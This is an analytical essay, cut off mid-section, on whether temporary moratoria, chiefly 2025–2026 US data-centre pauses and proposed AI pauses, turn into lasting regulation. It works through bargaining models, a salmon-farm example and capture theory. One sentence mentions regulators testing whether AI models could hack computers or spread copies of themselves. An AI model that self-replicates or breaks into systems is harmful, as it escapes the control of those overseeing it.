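# Do Temporary Moratoria Become Permanent Regulation? The "Price of Reentry" Argument and the Historical Record

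## What a moratorium is and what the "price of reentry" argument claims

A moratorium is a declared stop to an activity, presented as temporary by those who impose it. Governments have declared moratoria on commercial whaling, offshore oil drilling, genetically modified crops and some kinds of biological research, and scientists have occasionally agreed among themselves to hold off on an experiment. In 2025 and 2026 moratoria spread to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a working paper on American local government, counted at least 222 moratoria on data centres, renewable energy and battery storage in 30 states by April 2026, more than half of them less than a year old. The count is approximate because its Michigan total includes some pauses that communities had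 only proposed or considered.

Much of the dispute over moratoria is about what happens when they end. The "price of reentry" argument holds that a moratorium creates leverage over the industry it stops. To regain permission to operate, the industry will accept terms it would otherwise have fought, such as a licence, an inspectorate or a fee, and those terms remain after the moratorium ends. Reentry means resuming the stopped activity, and its price is whatever rules, oversight bodies or payments the industry must accept first. A lasting regime is the set of rules or the oversight body that stays in force afterwards.

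The phrase "price of reentry" has no identifiable author and is best treated as a label for the argument. People who come close to the argument speak of "leverage" or a "permit system", and most make only part of it.

### The four parts of a moratorium

Bommarito defines a development moratorium as a temporary prohibition that a government enacts to keep things as they are while it studies a problem or writes rules. A prohibition with no end would be a ban, and one with no planning behind it would be an arbitrary freeze. This definition suits zoning law, his subject, but fits less well when researchers agree among themselves to pause. It is therefore more useful to describe a moratorium by what it stops, who imposed it, how long it runs and what lifts it.

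A moratorium is often narrower than the headlines suggest. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide data-centre moratorium in the United States. According to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the order halts discretionary environmental permits for data centres that would draw more than 50 megawatts. The legislature had passed a bill that set the threshold at 20 megawatts. In Ohio, Oregon and Arizona, developers can still build, but new projects do not get the tax breaks that earlier ones got, according to Adelson's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*.

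A legislature, a governor, a county board, a research funder or the practitioners themselves may impose a moratorium. Who imposes it matters partly because some bodies lack the power to do so. According to Bommarito's survey, Pennsylvania and Virginia forbid local moratoria altogether. Officials can also stop an activity without declaring a moratorium, by leaving applications undecided. Such a de facto moratorium has no stated term and no condition that an applicant could try to meet.

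The stated terms of moratoria tend to be short. Bommarito's median is 365 days. Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking* (2026) found at least 52 Michigan communities with data-centre pauses, most initially set for six months to a year. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* describes one of the longer proposals, an Oklahoma bill that would pause construction until 2029 while a state commission studies the effects.

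The price of reentry argument depends mostly on the lifting condition, the event that ends the moratorium. Suppose, for example, that a coastal state stops issuing permits for new salmon farms and says the halt will last a year.

In the simplest draft, the order expires on December 31 unless someone renews it. Lawyers call this automatic expiry, or a sunset clause. If the legislature passes nothing by then, permits resume in January under the old rules.

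Suppose the same moratorium instead ends when the fisheries agency finds that new farms will not infect wild salmon, which the agency expects to do within the year. The industry's return then depends on a study and on the official who has to sign it. A cautious official can prolong the moratorium by asking for another season of data.

Another draft could end the stop when the legislature enacts a salmon-farming law, which the sponsors promise by December. New farms would then be kept out for as long as the legislature was deadlocked, and an opponent of salmon farming would only need to block the law. A press office could describe any of these drafts as a one-year pause.

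The data-centre measures of 2026 include all of these designs. New York's order runs for up to a year. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to freeze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state completes an audit (Depp, 2026, *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*). A federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction until Congress passes AI legislation, which, according to S&P Global (2026), would have to include government review of AI products before release.

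### Five ways a moratorium can end

According to the price of reentry argument, officials lift a moratorium in exchange for lasting regulation, which is one of five ways a moratorium can end. Social Circle, a city in Georgia, is a small example from Bommarito's inventory. It imposed a 90-day moratorium on data centres in September 2025, extended it once, and in January 2026 replaced it with a permanent rule that allows data centres only with a special use permit.

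A moratorium can also lapse. Douglas County and Troup County, in the same state, each adopted a 90-day moratorium in 2025, and Bommarito found no documented rules that replaced either one. Officials can also renew a moratorium past the end date they first set. DeKalb County adopted a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 and extended it twice, to June 2026, while its planners worked on a five-tier classification of data centres. Bommarito recorded 17 extensions across 98 of the instruments he examined.

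Industries most fear that a moratorium will become a ban, but zoning law often makes this difficult. Michigan's zoning act, for instance, does not let a municipality exclude a land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it and suitable land exists. *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours restrictions, cites a narrower ban in Groton, Connecticut, which prohibits data centres larger than 12,500 square feet.

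The remaining possibility is repeal. Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt a data-centre moratorium, and a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning power. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it and replaced it with a development checklist.

Hill County is hard to classify because it repealed its moratorium, but developers there now face that checklist, which they did not face before. WilmerHale notes that many jurisdictions rescind a moratorium or let it lapse once permanent standards are in place, and Bommarito recommends a clause that ends the moratorium on a set date or when permanent rules take effect, whichever comes first. The way a moratorium legally ends is therefore a poor guide to whether regulation remains. It is better to look at which rules are in force the day after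 and how much they demand, since a checklist and a licensing agency are both lasting but have little else in common. It is too early to say which ending is most common for data centres, because more of the moratoria in Bommarito's inventory were still running in April 2026 than had ended in any one of these ways.

### Three claims in one argument

Someone who says that temporary moratoria become permanent regulation may be making any of these claims:

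- Intention: advocates want the stop as leverage for obtaining rules.
- Effect: the stop yields stricter rules than would otherwise pass.
- Persistence: the stop, or the rules that succeed it, outlast the reason for them.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. Advocates may want leverage from a moratorium and get none. A county that wanted only a year to study the issue may end up with rules that its board would never have passed in an ordinary session. Strict rules may also disappear once the problem they address is gone.

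#### Intention

A weak form of the intention claim is easy to support, because advocates openly say that they want rules at the end. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) reports Hochul's announcement that New York would use the time to "build a nation-leading regulatory framework". AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* asks for a national stop until public protections are in place. The bluntest demand, in the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of frontier models should not sell stock to the public until Congress has enacted licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops.

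The stronger form holds that advocates value a moratorium for the pressure it puts on an industry. There is less evidence for this, and it comes largely from onlookers. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Data Centers* (2026) describes the Sanders bill as "using infrastructure as leverage to compel regulatory action", but those are the reporter's words, not the senator's. The bill also puts at least as much pressure on Congress as on companies, since no company could end the moratorium by agreeing to terms. WilmerHale, whose alert advises developers, writes that moratoria like New York's could operate as "governmental leverage to develop generally applicable standards". Hochul's order gives this reading some support, because it also provides for a framework to guide local negotiations over infrastructure improvements, childcare investments, direct financial support, wages and hiring.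 That is about as close to a literal price as any of these measures comes. But WilmerHale's view of how the order could work is weak evidence of what Hochul wanted from it.

Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier allege a different intention in *The problem with pausing data centers*, an op-ed published on April 7, 2026, about two weeks after Sanders introduced his bill. Koopman runs the Abundance Institute, where Frazier is a senior fellow. They argue that a pause on data centres is a pause on AI, because computing is the foundation of AI, and that the bill would hand the power to ration progress "to whoever controls the permitting process". They call the bill "a naked effort to pause AI altogether", which would make the pause itself the goal and leave nothing to bargain over.

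Koopman and Frazier's main evidence is the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause. They write that no pause followed, nothing fundamentally broke, and in three years nobody proposed a feasible version of the governance regime that the pause was supposed to allow time for. That last complaint conflicts with the price of reentry argument, because advocates who have proposed no terms cannot demand them as a condition for lifting a moratorium. It is also disputable, since *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's 2023 survey of the debate, already included the option of pausing "only until we've set up the regulatory agency", with regulators testing whether new models could hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Koopman and Frazier could answer that this was never feasible. But they do not claim that a moratorium produces stricter rules or outlives its purpose, so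 they are not a source for either claim.

#### Effect

The effect claim is the hardest of the three to establish, because it compares what happened with what would have happened. A moratorium that ended in new rules does not prove it, since the rules might have come anyway. Loudoun County in Virginia has no legal authority to impose a blanket moratorium, but in March 2025 its board ended the automatic right to build data centres in key industrial districts and required a special exception instead. Depp, a critic of moratoria, describes a similar case in Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster permits and tax incentives to developers who met voluntary standards. The state House then voted 134 to 68 to write those standards into law. Depp warns that an optional programme can "supply the blueprint for regulation", and he may be right, but this programme did not stop anyone from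 building. He criticises moratoria themselves as "political rationing" and a "political veto".

Mittal, a former Republican congressional staffer, comes closer to a claim about what pauses cause. In *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, he argues that any real pause on AI would require the government to define the banned activity, measure dangerous capabilities and decide which organisations deserve exceptions, which he calls a "domestic permit system". If he is right, the pause itself would create the permit system, without any bargain. That does not mean the permits would outlast the pause, and Mittal gives no reason to think they would.

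In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht favours transparency rules and independent audits for AI developers, and he expects calls for a pause to make such measures politically harder to pass. Advocates sometimes invoke a "radical flank" effect, in which a movement's extreme wing makes its moderates look reasonable. Leicht replies that this requires moderates who share the movement's aims, and he sees none, noting that centrist Democrats repudiated the whole premise of the Sanders bill within hours. He predicts that lawmakers will condemn the pause because doing so is an easy way to show that their own proposals are not hostile to technology.

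His evidence is the first week's reaction to one bill, and events in New York fit his account less well. Adelson recounts that the sponsors there first proposed a three-year pause, the legislature cut it to one year, and Hochul had been sceptical of any statewide moratorium. She then signed a narrower one. But these changes scaled back the moratorium itself, and it is still unknown whether the eventual rules will be stricter than those New York would have adopted without it.

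#### Persistence

The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* says "the pause isn't temporary" and likens opposition to data centres to earlier opposition to nuclear power. Nuclear plants have supplied about 19% of American electricity since the late 1980s, while China has kept building them. A plateau that long can have many causes, so anyone arguing that temporary pauses become permanent has to show that a pause, or the rules that followed one, accounts for it.

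Exowatt's *A data center moratorium is a moratorium on America's future* makes a tighter argument, based on the condition for lifting the moratorium. Congress has passed no meaningful AI law in years of discussion, so a moratorium that only such a law can lift is likely to be an "indefinite ban with no realistic off-ramp". Exowatt is an energy company with a commercial interest in data centres, but its reasoning is sound for moratoria of this design. It doesn't apply to New York's order, which has an end date.

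Other writers worry more about the institutions that would enforce a pause than about the pause itself. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that the global institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny". Some people who are open to slowing AI also worry about enforcement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are willing to prepare for a slower pace of development, but one of their criteria for any measure is that it should not set up a new regulatory apparatus "likely to be misused". Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 letter, makes a milder forecast. It predicts that as a six-month moratorium nears its end, some people will want to extend it, others to lift it, and others to replace it with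 a different framework, but it does not predict which group will prevail.

The persistence claim is about rules that outlast their reason, so how long a rule has lasted is not enough to settle it. A limit on data centre noise, for example, has a reason as long as data centres are noisy. Its critics would need to show that the noise has stopped or that the limit never reduced it.

### The advocates' answer

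Advocates reply that the rules are needed anyway and that the pause gives officials time to write them. Adelson lists three decisions a state has to make: whether to keep subsidising data centres, how operators will pay for the extra power and water infrastructure, and how the public will take part in choosing sites. She argues that officials cannot make these decisions well while new projects keep arriving. Anne Kelles, a sponsor of the New York bill, said the pause gives the state time to "put enforceable protections in place" before it approves projects whose effects could last for decades. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that a community whose zoning code does not cover a new land use owes its residents the missing regulations. Michigan townships often responded to wind turbines in the same way in the early 2000s.

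American land-use law partly supports the reply. Bommarito reports that courts in every jurisdiction that has addressed the question hold a moratorium invalid if the government stops development but does none of the study it promised. California also requires a written progress report ten days before an interim ordinance expires. A county that declares a moratorium and drafts no rules therefore takes a legal risk, so new rules at the end of a local moratorium are not evidence of a hidden motive.

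The reply that advocates want only time is weaker when a moratorium has no end date. If time is all they want, they should accept a moratorium that expires on schedule whether or not the rules are ready. AI Now calls for a "time-bound" national moratorium, yet the first model it recommends is the Sanders bill, whose moratorium would last until Congress legislates. Adelson writes that moratoria make sense "absent the industry meaningfully engaging" in providing protections and answers to the public, so she is asking for time but also for some pressure on the industry.

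## How a moratorium changes what an industry and a legislature will accept

A moratorium puts pressure on a legislature by changing what happens when its members fail to agree. Before the moratorium, deadlock lets the industry keep operating under the old rules, but once a moratorium that only a new law can lift is in force, deadlock keeps the industry shut. Economists use the term "reversion point" for the policy that applies when negotiators fail to agree, and much of the "price of reentry" argument is about the effects of changing it.

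### Why a bad default helps whoever writes the proposal

The usual starting point is the model of local referendums in Romer and Rosenthal (1978), *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official called the agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that residents can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law, which in some places is zero. Residents who wanted a modest budget may vote for a lavish one if the alternative is having no schools. The more they dislike the fallback, the more the official can ask for.

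Another of their examples is a highway department that has to demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for its replacement. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge wouldn't depend on the old one's condition, as long as the new bridge was worth building at all.

To apply this to a moratorium, suppose again that a coastal state is arguing over new salmon farms. Policies range in strictness from 0, which is no rules, to 12, which is a full stop. A rule at 3 might require farms to register and report disease, while a rule at 10 might allow only closed tanks on land. The pivotal voter is the legislator whose consent decides whether a proposal passes. She would most like a 3, and she accepts any proposal at least as close to 3 as the reversion point is. The chair of the fisheries committee, who decides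 what comes to a vote, wants 10.

With no moratorium, the reversion point is 0, which is 3 steps from her ideal. She will accept anything up to 6, which is also 3 steps away, so the chair proposes 6 and gets it. If a full stop is in force until a new law passes, the reversion point is 12, which is 9 steps from her ideal. She will now accept anything on the scale, so the chair proposes 10 and gets it. The moratorium moves the result 4 steps in his favor without changing either person's views on salmon.

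This result depends heavily on who controls the agenda. Suppose the chair is instead an ally of the industry who wants no rules at all. The pivotal voter would rather have no rules than no farms, so when the reversion point is a full stop, the chair can reopen the industry without any rules. If any legislator can offer amendments, somebody can propose 3, which the pivotal voter prefers to everything else.

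| Who controls the proposal | Outcome if the default is no rules (0) | Outcome if the default is a full stop (12) |
|---|---|---|
| A chair who wants 10 | 6 | 10 |
| A chair who wants 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody (open amendments) | 3 | 3 |

A moratorium leads to stricter rules only if someone who wants strict rules controls what comes to a vote, so an advocate who wins a moratorium and then loses control of the committee has gained very little.

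Romer and Rosenthal's model is simpler than a real legislature. It covers a single vote with no uncertainty and no trading of favours, and they warned that legislatures offer more room for deals than referendums do. They had no results yet, but they proposed a test in Oregon, where school districts could raise a certain sum without a vote. That sum depended on a figure from 1916, so it varied widely between districts and was often zero. They predicted that districts with a low allowance would spend more than otherwise similar districts. The model is a good account of how a default could matter, but it doesn't estimate how much it matters in practice.

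### How the moratorium passes in the first place

The obvious difficulty with this example is that the pivotal voter would vote against the moratorium that later leaves her so much worse off, because a full stop is 9 steps from her ideal and the existing policy of no rules is only 3.

An accident is one way around this. Suppose a storm breaks open several farms, diseased fish reach a wild salmon run, and the pivotal voter's ideal jumps to 7. Having no rules is now 7 steps from her ideal and a full stop is only 5, so she votes for the stop. She would also accept rules at 10, but nobody has written them. A licensing system may take a year to draft, while a moratorium can pass within days.

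By the time the chair has a draft, the headlines have faded and the voter is back at 3. But the stop is still in force as the reversion point, so the voter accepts 10. Without the stop, she would have compared the draft with having no rules, and the chair would have had to settle for 6. The obvious historical comparison is the moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed a blowout.

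In this model, the moratorium matters only because the voter's alarm fades before the rules are ready. If she were still at 7 when the draft arrived, the chair would get 10 with or without a moratorium. Critics can fairly describe the moratorium as locking in a panic. Advocates can answer that public attention often fades while the danger stays the same, in which case the voter's return to 3 is the mistake. This dispute can't be settled with the model, because her preferences are one of its assumptions.

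A voter who looks ahead might refuse the stop even after the accident. Each month she remains alarmed, the stop leaves her 2 steps better off than having no rules. Each month after that, she lives with rules at 10 instead of 6, which leaves her 4 steps worse off. If she weighs all months equally, she should agree only if she expects the alarm to last at least twice as long as the rules that follow it.

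Legislators seem to face this problem. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, give the example of public spending in a recession. Fiscal conservatives may agree that more spending would help for now, but vote against it because they expect their opponents to block any later cut. In the paper's model, each side gives up some present benefit to protect its position in the next negotiation, and very patient negotiators can end up in complete gridlock. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) extends the analysis and finds that this distortion grows with the degree of consensus an institution requires. By that logic, a moratorium with no end date should be hardest both to pass and to lift where several parties each hold a veto.

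A governor or regulator can avoid the problem by acting alone. If a governor can suspend permits by order, the reversion point moves to 12 without the pivotal voter's consent. Governors Hochul and Abbott used executive powers of this kind for data centres in 2026. The legislature can still pass a law lifting the order, so the leverage lasts only while the governor can veto that law or an ally can keep it from a vote.

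A moratorium may also pass because voters are short-sighted. In a county where nobody has applied to build a salmon farm, the county loses nothing this year from a one-year stop, and a commissioner who looks no further may vote for it even if no accident has prompted it. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, build their main model around a voter of roughly this type, who judges each proposal by its immediate payoff while the proposer plans ahead. When the voter also plans ahead, she rejects some proposals she would otherwise accept and accepts some she would otherwise reject.

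Their work also suggests how an industry could protect itself. Suppose the salmon industry had supported mild rules at 3 before the accident. After the accident, the pivotal voter's ideal is 7, which is 4 steps from the existing rules and 5 from a full stop, so she votes against the moratorium. When her alarm fades, the existing rules match her ideal, and she rejects any change the chair proposes. The industry is therefore better off accepting 3 early than facing 10 later.

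The chair has the opposite incentive and may prefer no rules to mild ones. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite a grassroots environmental coalition that opposed the 2009 American climate bill, partly because a "landmark" law would make it harder to mobilise the public for stronger measures. Advocates who refuse a compromise may therefore be reasonable, but they run the risk that the accident that would strengthen their position may never come.

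### What automatic expiry takes away

Now suppose the moratorium expires in 12 months whether or not the legislature has acted. The pivotal voter, back at 3, can wait a year instead of choosing between the chair's proposal and a permanent stop. After that year, the reversion point is 0 again and the chair can get no more than 6.

She is still worse off if she waits for the moratorium to end. Over the next 60 months, she would spend 12 under a full stop, 9 steps from her ideal, and 48 under rules at 6, which is 3 steps away. That puts her 4.2 steps from her ideal on average, so she will accept rules up to 7.2 today rather than wait. With an end date, the moratorium gains the chair 1.2 steps instead of the 4 it gained him without one, and the gain shrinks each month.

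A sunset clause also makes a moratorium easier to pass. If the moratorium expires once the alarm subsides, voters get the protection they want after an accident without giving up anything in later negotiations. Dziuda and Loeper support sunset provisions for this reason, and Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017), a summary of their work, notes that legislators who could credibly commit to short-term measures might respond more readily to economic shocks. The moratoria that are easiest to pass therefore give advocates the least leverage afterwards.

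However, an expiry date does not always weaken the proposer. If the accident has permanently moved the pivotal voter to 7, she dreads the moratorium lapsing and farms reopening with no rules, so the chair can bring his draft to a vote in the last week and get his full 10. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about proposals to end federal programmes every few years unless Congress renewed them. An agency whose programme most legislators wanted to keep could use the threat of a zero budget to win a larger budget. They concluded that a default above zero would control spending better.

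The equivalent for a moratorium would be a clause that replaces it with moderate interim rules on a fixed date. If those rules were set at 3, a pivotal voter who preferred 3 would reject anything stricter or looser, and the chair would gain nothing from delay.

Deadlines can also strengthen a proposer who has several chances to make an offer. According to *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), a theoretical paper, knowing the deadline three rounds ahead is enough for the proposer to get her favourite policy in almost any problem of dividing benefits among voters. The result does not apply to the salmon scale, where a pivotal voter who has accepted 6 will block anything stricter, however many rounds remain. It could apply when the terms include money or jobs for particular districts, because the proposer can then build a new majority in each round.

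All of this assumes that people believe the moratorium will expire on its stated date. If officials can easily extend it, as some renewal rules allow, the voter has to treat expiry as possible, not certain, and some of the leverage returns.

### What a firm will pay to reopen

The industry has to decide whether to fight new rules or accept them. Suppose a company plans over H months and could earn a profit of π a month from a new salmon farm. The moratorium has T months left. If the company accepts the proposed rules, it can open the farm at once and pay a compliance cost of k a month, for a total profit of H(π − k).

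If it holds out, it earns nothing for T months. There is then a chance s that the moratorium ends on time with no rules, and the company earns π in each of the remaining H − T months. Otherwise it stays shut for the rest of the period. Holding out is therefore worth sπ(H − T) on average. Setting the two totals equal gives the highest monthly compliance cost that the company will accept:

k = π(1 − s(H − T)/H)

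Suppose a company would earn a profit of 100 a month over a 60-month horizon, but faces a moratorium with 12 months left. If it is certain that the moratorium will expire on time with no rules, it will accept rules costing up to 20 a month to resume business now, because waiting would lose a fifth of its total profit. If it thinks the chance of such an expiry is one half, it will accept up to 60. If it sees no chance, it will accept up to 100, its whole profit.

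Doubt about whether a moratorium will end gives a regulator more leverage than a longer moratorium does. To make the company accept 60 through delay alone, the state would need a 36-month moratorium that was certain to expire. Officials gain leverage even if they only seem willing to extend a moratorium, because the company acts on what it believes. A de facto moratorium, like the one on genetically modified crops in Europe, gives companies no end date on which to base an estimate of s.

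The formula probably overstates the pressure, because it assumes the company stays closed for the whole horizon unless the moratorium expires cleanly. Suppose instead that the company expects the moratorium to end after 12 months, with equal chances of no rules and of rules that cost 60 a month. It would then expect to earn an average of 70 a month for 48 months by waiting, so it would pay no more than 44 a month to open today.

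The formula also doesn't discount future profit, so a dollar in the fifth year counts as much as a dollar now. A company that needs income soon, perhaps because it is paying interest on land it cannot use, would accept a higher cost than the formula gives. And the formula is written as though one company could reopen its farm by agreeing to the rules. But when only a statute can lift the moratorium, the whole industry has to drop its opposition, and even that may not produce a legislative majority.

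The most important omission is relocation. If the company could earn 70 a month, after moving costs, by building the same farm in a neighbouring state, it would never accept a compliance cost above 30 at home, because it would earn more by leaving.

| Chance that the moratorium ends on time with no rules | Highest monthly cost accepted if the company cannot move | Highest monthly cost accepted if it can earn 70 elsewhere |
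|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0 | 100 | 30 |

Companies' ability to relocate makes no difference when a moratorium is certain to expire, but when expiry is in doubt, it removes most of the leverage that the doubt gives officials. A county that stops a project before construction begins therefore has little leverage if the next county is eager for it. A national moratorium leaves companies fewer alternatives, and an oil company can move its rig but not the oilfield. If companies do leave, the moratorium becomes in effect a local ban, and nobody remains to accept the price of reentry. That may satisfy residents who never wanted the farms, but it is a poor result for officials who wanted a well-regulated industry.

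### Threats that politicians may prefer to sell

So far the concessions have been rules. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), the legal scholar Fred McChesney used the term "rent extraction" for politicians threatening an industry with costs and then accepting payment to withdraw the threat. Economists had mostly studied the opposite trade, in which companies pay politicians for favours such as protection from competitors. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, McChesney meant his theory to supplement that work.

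McChesney (2002) later restated the argument in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined*, using the example of a proposed $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. Brewers have already spent money on plants and advertising, which they expect to recover from years of sales above their running costs. The tax would take part of that income, so they would pay up to the amount of the loss to prevent it. Revenue from the tax would go to the Treasury, while campaign contributions made to stop it would go to the legislators.

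McChesney reports that politicians have slang for such proposals, including "milker bills" and "juice bills". He describes product-liability bills that came back to Congress year after year while manufacturers and trial lawyers kept contributing, and a surge of contributions from the medical industry when the Clinton administration threatened price controls in 1993. He also cites statistical studies of bills that legislators proposed and then withdrew, including *Rent Extraction through Political Extortion* (Beck, Hoskins and Connolly, 1992), as evidence that even a failed bill has effects.

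These examples support the claim that threats attract money more than the claim that legislators make threats to get it. The Clinton administration presumably wanted to change the health system, and contributions to members of Congress would have been a poor reason for the president to propose price controls. McChesney also tells of Jim Leach, an Iowa congressman who introduced a bill to reduce speculation in financial futures. An Illinois colleague told him it was shaping up as a "fetcher bill", one that would bring in contributions from its opponents. But Cardiss Collins, whom McChesney's story identifies as a recipient of futures-industry money, opposed the bill. If the money goes to legislators who oppose a bill, its sponsor needs some other reason to introduce it.

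Rent extraction would also produce a different legislative record than the price of reentry would. A politician who wants contributions does best by withdrawing the threat and renewing it later, so the theory predicts repeated proposals and few laws. The price of reentry argument predicts a moratorium that takes effect and rules that remain afterwards. The two can still overlap because, McChesney argues, licensing gives politicians a continuing opportunity to demand payment. He cites Adam Smith's observation that English kings seemed to require charters for corporations mainly to extort money. If a moratorium ends in a permit system, whoever controls the permits may use them for purposes other than protecting salmon health.

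His theory fits operating businesses better than proposed ones. A brewery is a good target because its owners have already paid for it and cannot easily take it elsewhere. A moratorium on new farms mostly affects companies that have bought land or equipment but not yet built, so they have less to lose and can more easily leave.

### The leverage of an industry that has already built

An industry that has already built is vulnerable to threats, but it can also be very hard to regulate. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). For supporters of a moratorium, this means that letting an industry grow while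 officials study it also shifts the bargain in the industry's favour.

In the salmon example, suppose the state imposes no moratorium and farms spread along the coast for ten years. Towns come to rely on the jobs and taxes, and the pivotal voter's ideal falls from 3 to 1. With no rules as the default, the strictest rule the chair can get her to accept falls from 6 to 2. She would vote for a full stop only if her ideal rose to at least 6, so an accident would have to alarm her far more than before to win her vote.

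Heavy investment therefore weakens the bargaining position of both sides. The company can't threaten to move a farm it has already built, so it would accept higher costs to keep operating, but the town has also come to depend on the farm. The side that would suffer less from a closure has more leverage, and a company with many sites can usually withstand losing one better than a small town can withstand losing its main employer.

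This is a strong argument for acting early but a weaker one for stopping everything. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people use it widely and build it into the economy. A full moratorium preserves the state's bargaining position but deprives it of much of the evidence it needs to write good rules. Legislators may then adopt strict rules against a danger that turns out to be small, or overlook a more serious one.

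Collingridge's remedies were mostly ways of keeping decisions reversible. Genus and Stirling write that they included keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment. They also note that many small units leave more choices than a few large ones. The salmon state, for example, might license a few small farms for three years and monitor the wild fish nearby. Officials would learn something about disease, and if the results were bad, few towns would yet depend on the farms.

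## Who gains from a moratorium and from the rules that end it

A moratorium on new salmon farms usually leaves the existing ones running, and their owners may be in no hurry to see it end because it keeps out new competitors. In the "price of reentry" argument, an industry is a single party that wants to return to business and will accept regulation to do so. Economists have long had reasons to doubt this, because regulation often benefits some firms at the expense of others.

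### Why firms sometimes want regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, so established firms would rather have the state limit entry. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Passengers paid higher fares as a result, but each lost too little to organise against the restriction, while each airline had a lot at stake.

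Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will support a moratorium that stops only newcomers, and will support the rules that follow if those also limit entry. It predicts weak opposition from the newcomers, since a company that hasn't opened yet has few employees who vote in the district. The theory has more difficulty explaining a moratorium that shuts down established firms too. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation plainly burdens the industry it covers, but he considered such cases exceptional.

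His account has little room for people who campaign for a rule because they believe in it. Bruce Yandle gave them a central role in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, and in an earlier government job he had reviewed costly regulations in the hope of improving them. To his surprise, some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who support Sunday bar closings because they pick up the bars' customers. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians an argument they can repeat in public.

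A moratorium should therefore pass most easily when a group with a sincere cause and a group with a commercial interest both want it. The two may disagree about how it should end. The sincere group might accept rules that make the activity safe, while the commercial group wants rules that keep its rivals out, even if they don't improve safety. Yandle also thought such rules would be hard to repeal, since their beneficiaries had already made political sacrifices to get them. He expected reform mainly when technology, population, costs or public information changed. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wrote in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that which moral arguments win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

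Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a rule even when the rule raises its own costs. Suppose a disease-monitoring rule requires every salmon farm to have a full-time vet. This costs a large farm 20 cents a kilogram and small farms $1, because they have fewer fish to spread the expense over. If the small farms then raise their prices by 60 cents, the large farm can do the same and earn 40 cents more on every kilogram it sells. The large farm gains as long as the price rises by more than its average cost does and it doesn't lose too many sales. It can gain without driving anyone out of business, and it doesn't have to lose money first, as a firm does when it cuts prices to ruin a competitor.

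Salop and Scheffman's reasoning implies that firms will support a moratorium that hurts them less than it hurts their rivals, even if it stops some of their own work. After the moratorium, the same firms should favour rules with high fixed costs, such as audits and dedicated staff, because a large producer can spread those costs over more units.

### The incumbent that a moratorium spares

Suppose one salmon farm is already operating when the moratorium begins and a second company wants to open another. Competition would lower the price of fish, so the two farms together would earn less than the existing farm earns alone. Licensing rules would cost both farms money but also keep the second one small.

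| What happens | Existing farm's monthly profit | New farm's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| The moratorium continues | 100 | 0 |
| It ends and licensing replaces it | 85 | 10 |
| It ends with no new rules | 70 | 20 |

The new company would pay up to 10 a month to open under the licensing rules, and the existing farm would pay up to 15 to prevent that. If officials are open to offers, the existing farm can outbid the new company to keep the moratorium. If the moratorium looks certain to end, the existing farm will support the licensing rules instead, because they leave it 15 better off than unrestricted entry would. An observer might then conclude that the industry had accepted regulation as the price of reentry, even though the firm that lobbied for the rules had operated throughout the moratorium.

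But if a dozen companies want to open farms, their combined gain may exceed the existing farm's loss, although companies with no farms are hard to organise. An existing farm that plans to expand also loses from a moratorium that covers its own new pens. If officials close every farm after an outbreak, no company has a protected position and the whole industry has reason to bargain. The price of reentry argument is therefore most plausible when a moratorium stops firms that are already operating, and least plausible when it stops only newcomers.

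### Specialty hospitals

American hospital regulation offers a long test of this idea. In the early 2000s, doctors were investing in small hospitals that specialised in profitable work such as heart surgery and orthopaedics. Federal law generally barred doctors from referring Medicare patients to a business they owned, but made an exception for doctors who owned a share of a whole hospital.

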